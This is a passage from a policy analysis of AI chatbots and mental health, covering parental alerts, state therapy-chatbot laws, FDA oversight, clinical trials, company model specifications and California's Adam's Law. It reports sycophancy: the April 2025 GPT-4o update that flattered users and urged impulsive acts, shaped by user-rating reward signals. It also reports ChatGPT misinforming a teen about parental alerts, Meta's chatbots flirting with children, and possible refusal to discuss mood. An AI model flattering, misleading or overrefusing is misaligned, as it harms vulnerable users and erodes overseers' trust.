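OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert by email, text or push notification when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders on September 10, 2026. OpenAI also notifies linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026).

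Adults can choose their own contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes the process:

1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers examine the case. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.
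4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message. It gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no part of the chat.

This design handles privacy well because the user consents in advance, knows that an alert may follow, and chooses who receives it. But it can only help people who set it up before a crisis, and those who hide their despair from everyone they know may be the least likely to do so.

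The parental alerts performed badly when Common Sense Media tested them. Its testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. On another account, used for weeks before the August launch, 541 of 990 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but only two alerts arrived, one three days after the first serious disclosure. On a similar account used after the launch, 251 such prompts produced two alerts. Both came within an hour, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place.

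Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the test, but others had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a history of worrying chats rather than the severity of one message. That is plausible, though the testers used few accounts, and a very strict threshold could produce the same pattern. Either way, parents who rely on the alerts are likely to feel safer than they should.

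More alerts could put some children in danger. One of the test personas was a 14-year-old girl who wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Adam's Law accounts for this risk by making the duty to notify depend on the child's safety, but an operator usually knows about a dangerous home only if the child mentions it. No alert went out for her or for the other new accounts, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's system would have recognised the danger.

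Teenagers may also say less if they know that a parent could find out. Telling them is still better, because secret monitoring would destroy their trust when they discovered it. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT told one teenager it wouldn't contact parents, even though the account had parental alerts switched on. From July 2027, California will require that teenagers be told their parents may be contacted. Letting teenagers nominate an aunt or a teacher instead would reduce both problems. OpenAI was exploring an emergency contact for teenagers in August 2025, but its Trusted Contact feature accepts only adult users.

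### Psychosis and mania

Most crisis laws do not specifically cover users who are losing touch with reality. The protocols that states require deal mainly with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. According to MultiState's June 2026 comparison, Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. The comparison mentions no duty that applies to psychosis or mania. The June draft of Adam's Law might have covered some of these cases, because its parental alerts extended to severe psychological harm. The final law addresses such cases mainly through the operator's risk assessment.

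Companies have done more than the law requires, but not consistently. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and excitedly says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, which ChatGPT might have treated as play and encouraged. By October, GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the August version. The improvement was much larger than for suicide, mostly because the starting point was so low. Yet the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 cover only self-harm and harm to others, and Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. The fall in ChatGPT's hotline referrals for psychosis and mania suggests that users with these symptoms still get less reliable help.

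Extending the existing protocols to psychosis would be difficult. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania are rarer than signs of suicidal planning. At the estimated rate, only 6% of the people flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would show signs of psychosis or mania. Ordinary religious belief, fiction and jokes can resemble delusions. A person who thinks they are under surveillance might take an alert to their family as proof.

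A suicide hotline may not be what users with signs of psychosis need most. Someone who has not slept for days and hears voices needs an in-person medical assessment. Legislators could start with duties that do little harm when the detector is wrong. The protocol could require the chatbot to stop endorsing delusional beliefs, ask about sleep and safety, and encourage the user to contact a doctor or someone they trust. Alerts to other people could wait until companies have shown that they can detect psychosis accurately.

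## Governing chatbots offered or used as therapy

A company that offers a chatbot as treatment is subject to two older bodies of law, in addition to any crisis duties. Each American state has its own licensing law, which determines who may practise therapy there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces medical device regulation, which determines which products a company may sell to treat an illness.

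### Why the stated purpose matters

Under federal law, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a medical device, but a "general wellness" tool that only encourages healthy habits is not. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Replika, whose maker can say that it calms anxiety without submitting it to the FDA, because the company does not claim that it treats a diagnosable condition. Licensing laws also depend largely on whether a company offers "therapy", so the same software can face very different rules depending on how its maker describes it.

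| What the company says | State licensing law | Federal device law |
|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for any task" | Usually does not apply | Usually does not apply |
| "Helps you handle stress" | Depends on the state | Usually treats it as a wellness product |
| "Treats depression" | Applies | Applies |

The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software that it could regulate as a device, a practice it calls enforcement discretion.

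### What the states allow

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it to support a recorded session. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves the plan. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

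The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, but not FDA-authorised devices. A company could therefore probably keep selling an untested "self-help" chatbot in Illinois. Even with good trial results and a team of psychiatrists, however, a company could not offer its chatbot as treatment unless a court ruled that federal device law overrides the Act.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, is similar. It bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, and from offering one programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Utah's HB 452 of the same year allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. It covers a chatbot if a reasonable person would believe that it can provide therapy, so a disclaimer in the small print may not exempt it.

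Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 1, 2026, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Orrick reports that a growing number of statutes contain this kind of rule. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies this kind of rule to health care in general.

| State law | Main rule | What a company may still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and AI may not talk to their clients therapeutically | Office tools for therapists; self-help products that do not claim to be therapy |
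| Nevada | No AI built or advertised to provide mental health care | Office tools for therapists; self-help products |
| Utah | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; limits on advertising and on sharing users' data | A chatbot that offers therapy, if it follows these rules |
| Tennessee | No posing as a licensed mental health professional | A supportive chatbot that makes no such claim |
| California (AB 489) | No implying that the AI holds a health care licence | A supportive chatbot that makes no such claim |

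The laws in Tennessee and California prevent a particular deception but don't make the conversation safer. Utah's law does more but doesn't require a company to prove that its chatbot helps anyone.

### The FDA's position

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them of this kind, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA described an imaginary therapy chatbot and asked how the committee's advice would change as its use widened:

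- **Prescribed to adults with major depression who are not in therapy.** Members thought it could shorten waits and reach more people, but worried about missed signs of danger, bad advice and overuse. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, and they wanted clinicians to oversee its early use.
- **Sold without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis.** The committee would consider this only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use.
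- **Sold without a prescription to diagnose and treat people on its own.** Members said current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts.
- **Used by patients aged 21 or under.** They asked for large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians, and expressed "strong discomfort" with use that no clinician supervises.

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The agency set up a pilot called TEMPO through a December notice in the Federal Register (2025). The pilot lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices through a new Medicare payment programme while they collect data on how patients fare. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, to the pilot in August 2026.

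Limbic's service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to give Medicare patients 20-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Limbic's clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts as they happen and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. These exclusions make the pilot safer, but it will provide little evidence about the people whom chatbots seem most likely to harm.

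Also in August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds, proposing to rank them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, describes three kinds of evidence in the paper: laboratory benchmarks, tests with real users, and monitoring after release. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had warned the committee against this, saying that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later.

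Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments on the paper by November. The FDA does not appear to have issued guidance since. For *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026), who writes for an app company, checked the FDA's list on September 29 and found 1,614 AI devices, but still no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has thus let at least one such product treat patients without authorising any.

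### What purpose-built systems have achieved

In the best-known trial, published in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. They enrolled 210 American adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

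Therabot users had improved by 7.9 points on a 27-point depression scale after eight weeks, compared with 4.2 points for people on the waiting list, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial. At four weeks, their advantage in anxiety and in concerns about weight was about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large.

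Dartmouth's own account of its Therabot trial, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), highlights a 51% fall in depression symptoms. But the waiting-list group improved by about half as much, so Therabot cannot account for the whole fall. The article also quotes the senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, comparing the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, although the trial did not assign anyone to a human therapist. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and volunteers may have been unusually open to AI.

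Staff also read every message Therabot sent, usually soon afterwards, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. At that rate of roughly one safety contact for every seven users, a product with a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety contacts in eight weeks. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team. Its first author, Michael Heinz, said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health fully on its own.

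Other trials are less impressive. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared another Limbic product with digital CBT workbooks in a trial of 540 adults. People engaged with the app 2.4 times as much, but it was only as effective as the workbooks over six weeks.

A Czech-led trial suggests that a chatbot may not have to be built for therapy to reduce symptoms of depression. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to neither for three weeks, and analysed 147 of them. Both chatbots reduced scores on one of two depression scales by similar amounts, and neither significantly improved anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference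 between them. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so it can't show that ChatGPT is as safe as a product built for therapy for someone who is seriously ill.

Limbic's own study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, found a clearer advantage for purpose-built software. The company randomly assigned 227 people with mild concerns to a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Innolitics reports that clinicians who read the transcripts without knowing their source rated Limbic's version the most competent, but the study did not measure whether anyone recovered. A good reason to keep clinicians involved is that Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risk to others scored only 0.69 out of a perfect 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

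*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a review from November 2026, found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.4 standard deviations in pooled results from ten studies with 1,301 participants. This is a small to moderate effect. Eight studies found no significant effect on anxiety. Therabot's large effects may therefore be hard to repeat.

### Treatment by products that disclaim it

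Most people who seek help from a chatbot don't use any of these products. They use general-purpose chatbots whose operators say they do not provide treatment, so device law usually doesn't apply. The chair of the FDA's committee opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. A month later, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) of the research institute Data & Society argued in a comment to the agency that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use".

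Users may not realise how few protections they have. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protected their conversations as it would a session with a therapist. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but it is easy to make when a chatbot sounds like a therapist.

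Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that the line between wellness products and treatment is also flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Another speaker urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. That would close the gap, but operators might then have to seek authorisation for any chatbot that people confide in, or stop it from discussing feelings. Regulating what a chatbot does in these conversations would be more practical.

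### Adam's Law and children

Adam's Law takes this approach for children. From July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioural health. The rule applies even if the operator has never described its product as therapy. It exempts chatbots designed for diagnosis or treatment that are regulated both by the FDA as medical devices and under HIPAA.

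No generative AI mental health product has FDA authorisation, and the trials the committee wants for young patients would take years. The HIPAA condition may be another obstacle, because that law mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. An app sold directly to families might not qualify even if the FDA authorised it.

The law also doesn't define "treat". Telling a 15-year-old that she has bipolar disorder is clearly an attempt to diagnose her, but suggesting a breathing exercise before an exam might or might not count as treating anxiety. A cautious operator could make its chatbot refuse to discuss mood at all. The law reduces this risk by expressly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. California could also make clear that ordinary coping advice is not treatment.

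### Tested products and accountable professionals

Developers argue that strict rules keep the wrong products off the market. Jacobson urged the FDA not to require prescriptions or a separate approval for each diagnosis, partly because so many people already use unregulated language models. A ban like Illinois's does little to stop someone from confiding in ChatGPT, but it discourages companies from running trials and hiring clinicians, because they could not sell the result as therapy. Read literally, the Illinois ban also prevents a licensed therapist from using Unpacked with a client, even though a clinician supervises every patient.

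Supporters of the Illinois law want someone to be held accountable for bad care. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez, who championed the bill, compared therapy chatbots to people who pretend to have medical training. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot has no licence to lose if it harms a client. FDA authorisation would not necessarily solve this problem. Abrams warned that a company could use it to defend itself against people its product had harmed, and a committee member said it remained unclear whether the developer, the clinician or the patient would be responsible. Jacobson thought the developer should be mainly responsible.

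The case for accountability is strong, but it doesn't justify banning every AI system from talking to patients. A state could instead require a named, licensed clinician to take responsibility for each patient, and allow only products that have done well in a controlled trial. These rules would permit a product like Therabot as the researchers ran it, but exclude a chatbot that is presented as therapy without trial evidence or a responsible clinician.

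A supervision rule would need staffing requirements, because a clinician with more patients is less likely to notice when one of them gets worse. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that AI lets the company support far more patients because the company depends less on the supply of clinicians. When a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a supervision rule with too few staff, the head of one app company replied that regulators should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

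## Setting company rules for how the model behaves

No clinician oversees most of the conversations people have with general-purpose chatbots. What a distressed user reads there depends mainly on the company's own rules and on how well it has trained the model to follow them. A company turns its rules into behaviour in roughly six steps:

1. Staff write a specification, which describes how the model should behave and often gives examples of good and bad replies.
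2. Developers train the model on sample answers. They then let it write its own and score them with several reward signals, which may cover accuracy, safety, adherence to the specification and how much users liked the reply.
3. Product teams write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They also decide what the chatbot remembers and which model handles sensitive conversations.
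4. Before release, the company runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to chat with the model and tries it on a small number of users.
5. After release, staff watch user feedback and automated warnings.
6. If the model misbehaves, the company rewrites the system prompt, restores an earlier version or retires the model.

The last two steps can work quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because monitoring tools detected more flagged content.

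A model can behave badly even when its specification is good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, or accidentally teach the opposite of what the Spec says. No training covers every situation, and a model that has learned to give the right answers for the wrong reasons can behave differently in a new one. OpenAI also writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do, so it is better evidence of how the company intends its models to behave than of how they currently behave.

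### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) covers three of the main psychological risks:

- On flattery, a model that a user asks for criticism should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".
- On dependence, it may not form a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".
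- On delusions, it should try to "recognize potential signs of delusions or mania and respond safely and empathetically".

In one example, a user says that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The model should acknowledge that he has noticed a pattern, mention coincidence and ask about times when what the newscasters said didn't match his thoughts. If he adds that this is stressing him and asks why they are targeting him, the model should now suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and tell him where to find urgent help. In another example, a user has gone two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". The model should encourage the user to rest and talk to someone close to them, and should not search for fares.

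OpenAI's rule on dependence is a "root" rule, which neither users nor the developers who build apps on its models can switch off. Its rule against sycophancy is a default, so a user can ask for uncritical encouragement. This respects adults who want such encouragement, but the people it harms most may also be the most likely to ask for it.

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the document in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

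Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026. The company relies more on explaining its reasons and less on fixed rules. It wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance" against a person's real interests. Claude may give emotional support, but should also show that it cares whether the person has other support. Claude's system prompts have addressed mania and psychosis more explicitly, telling the model not to reinforce beliefs that seem to come from such a state. Relying on the model's judgement may work better in unforeseen situations, while OpenAI's worked examples make it easier for an outsider to tell when a model has broken the rules.

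Anthropic's own figures show a gap between the document and the model's behaviour. In a 2026 study that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It looked partly for a willingness to push back, so it may have counted some chatbot replies as sycophantic when they were only polite about someone's faith. Still, being agreeable about spirituality carries risks. Psychiatrists have described patients who came to believe, after long conversations with chatbots, that they were communicating with the dead.

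### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI's developers had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish experiments separating the changes' effects.

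Before the launch, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance had not become part of the process either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts.

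The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to the views of staff who chat with the model, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

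The GPT-5.6 release in 2026 suggests that the first promise leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company released the model despite the setback in its self-harm tests, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users. Counting bad replies is a much better test than asking whether users are pleased, but OpenAI again let reassuring results from live use outweigh worrying results from its own tests.

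GPT-4o remained available after OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI meant to retire the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. OpenAI didn't change the access it sells to other developers at that point.

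### Engagement against safety

The April update went wrong partly because users liked it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that engagement can conflict with users' interests.

OpenAI has rules meant to settle this conflict in the user's favour. Under the Model Spec, a model may not pursue revenue for the company, and should tell a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI more broadly commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't check this, because the company doesn't publish its reward signals and their weights. Models can also develop habits that increase engagement without anyone intending it. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt a user to send another message.

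In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, about sycophantic and delusional output. They called it a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces the 16 safeguards they proposed. Several concern how a company runs itself:

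- keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to raise revenue
- name the executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional output, and judge staff on safety as well as growth
- prepare recall procedures with a record of success, and use them if the company can't stop dangerous output
- train the people who score replies to recognise sycophancy
- promptly tell users who may have received harmful replies
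- protect employees who raise concerns

The letter isn't binding, but the GPT-4o episode shows how some of these ideas could help. A named executive would have had to answer for overruling the testers. OpenAI could reverse the update within days because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A company can't do this once people have downloaded its model. Restoring an old version also doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice, so telling affected users matters as much as the recall.

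Separating revenue from safety is the hardest of these to carry out. The company could stop sales and growth teams from approving releases, but the April update went wrong in training, where a signal that usually improves a model also made it more agreeable. A more useful rule would bar companies from relying on user approval to release a model that their own testers object to.

### Keeping children away from companions

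Character.AI made the most drastic change of any large company. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters. The ban took full effect in late November, after a period of daily time limits. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company also introduced age checks. The ban goes further than any specification could, because it prevents romantic chats with 14-year-olds by blocking their access to open-ended chat altogether. But it takes away whatever comfort teenagers got from the product, and some will have moved to services with fewer safeguards.

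Meta's case shows that a company's written rules can themselves permit harmful behavior. In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and the subject of self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these include summaries of a teenager's chats, limits on which chatbots they can use and daily time limits. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, but not to its general assistant.

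A model that followed Meta's guidelines perfectly could still have flirted with a child, so better models would not have fixed the problem. When a company publishes its guidelines, parents and researchers can object to them without waiting for a journalist to obtain a copy.

OpenAI still lets teenagers use its service, but under stricter rules. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for under-18s, according to the company's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) goes further than the earlier ban on romantic role-play, saying that with teenagers ChatGPT should avoid romantic wording altogether, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or can feel. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for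 Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

### The conduct that Adam's Law names

Three weeks later, California put similar rules into law. From July 2027, under Adam's Law, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct by a companion chatbot:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others
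- attempting to diagnose or treat the child, unless the product is a regulated medical device
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or a suitable adult
- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child
- depicting the child or anyone else in such material, including in deepfakes
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
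- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as a way to keep the relationship going
- showing advertising in the chat that breaks the law's advertising rules
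- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide their use

The June draft had a shorter list, which ended with a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. Sycophancy counted as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, a test that drafters borrowed from California's privacy law on dark patterns.

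Legislators do not appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the term, but its definition may have been too hard to prove in court. A prosecutor would have had to show either why the company's chatbot agreed with a child or how agreeing affected engagement, and also how it affected the child's autonomy. None of this is visible in a transcript. But a judge can tell from a transcript whether the chatbot professed love or praised an ordinary homework answer as genius, and an engineer can test for both before release.

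A teachers' union wanted a ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship, and other groups wanted California to follow New York's bill. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author consider this. The final text covers romance and claims of a special relationship but doesn't ban simulated friendship outright.

After the change, the statute may not cover a chatbot that affirms a user's delusion. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her classmates are secretly filming her, and it calmly agrees and helps her list the evidence. It hasn't praised her, claimed a special bond or told her to keep quiet, so nothing on the list clearly applies. The June definition might have missed this too, because it covered preferences and desires but, unlike the vetoed AB 1064, did not mention beliefs. California could fill the gap by adding an item to the list for affirming a belief that appears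 to be delusional. Until then, operators have to address such cases in their risk assessments, and OpenAI's voluntary rule on delusions covers the girl better than the statute does.

### Romance and sex for adults

Company rules for adults vary more. Anthropic bars sexually explicit content, while xAI has offered flirtatious animated companions since 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults".

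On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI also introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight specialists in psychology, psychiatry and related fields. The council advises the company but can't veto its decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had objected strongly to the plan for erotica because they feared emotional dependence and access by minors. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Outsiders can't tell how much the advisers influenced that decision. Councils would be easier to judge if companies published the advice they received and explained any decision to reject it.

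Sexual content and emotional dependence are separate risks, and a company can treat them separately. When an adult confesses romantic feelings for ChatGPT, OpenAI wants the model to answer warmly and say that such feelings are fine if they don't harm the rest of the person's life. It must not say that it feels a special connection too, or that it sees the user as nobody else could. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on how OpenAI designs ChatGPT's personality, gives the company's reason, which is that giving the model a made-up past, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. A chatbot could follow these rules and still write an explicit story for an adult, while a companion that begs the user not to leave would break them even if it never mentioned sex.

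### Quick to change, and quick to change back

Company policy has clear advantages over law, including speed. OpenAI limited the damage from its GPT-4o update with a few lines of text on a Sunday night, whereas California's list of barred conduct will take effect almost two years after the veto of AB 1064. Companies can also set rules for situations that legislators find hard to define, such as how to answer someone who thinks the television is talking about him, and their rules protect adults in every state.

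The same freedom lets a company drop a protection as soon as it becomes expensive or unpopular. In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika. Many users were distraught, and within weeks the company restored it for existing customers. OpenAI's revival of GPT-4o followed a similar course. Users do grieve when they lose a companion, and a company should plan withdrawals with that in mind, but their grief also creates commercial pressure to keep a risky product available. In *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, So (2026) reports the argument of Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, that nobody can hold OpenAI to its word if it polices itself.

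Adam's Law makes some reversals harder. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must publish an accurate summary of its protections, so it can't drop one and leave the old description online. It must also assess the risks again before any "substantial modification" that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. But the operator initially decides which updates qualify. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so it might well have decided that the update didn't need a new assessment. California could prevent this by stating that any change to a model's reward signals or default personality counts as substantial.

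## Testing a chatbot for psychological harm

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must study how a new or substantially modified companion chatbot could harm them before releasing it. Adam's Law requires a written risk assessment covering four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of the chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
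- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- discrimination that breaks state or federal law

The operator must summarise the results and describe the methods of "any evaluation" of each harm. It must cite the public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) and research it consulted, and describe any outside experts who helped it develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests.

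The law sets no minimum number of test conversations and no pass mark. It also seems to exempt chatbots already on the market on July 1, 2027, until their next substantial modification. The June draft was stricter. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required annual assessments that considered differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. Business groups said that a chatbot has no such data before its release, which is true of a new product but not of an update to ChatGPT.

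### "Severe" harm to "a reasonable child"

Industry objected most to including psychological harm in the second item. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter to state senators, five business groups argued that companies already know how to apply legal standards for financial harm, privacy and discrimination. But children differ widely in age, resilience and support at home, the groups said, so developers, auditors and courts would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react to a chatbot's reply. They asked legislators to tie the items on privacy and discrimination to existing law. Legislators did so in the final text but kept the psychological item.

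The groups have a point, because the law doesn't define "severe", and "a reasonable child" may be the wrong standard. If a chatbot agrees with a 15-year-old that her classmates are secretly filming her, it might not affect an ordinary girl but could harm one in the early stages of psychosis. Read literally, the standard could exclude the children most at risk, although a court might instead ask how a reasonable child with the same illness would be affected.

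The dispute matters mostly for delusions and emotional dependence. It matters less for suicide and self-harm, which are physical harms and need only be reasonably foreseeable. Regardless of the dispute, an operator would be wise to test how its chatbot responds to vulnerable children, since it can easily foresee that some of its users will be unwell.

### Four ways to test

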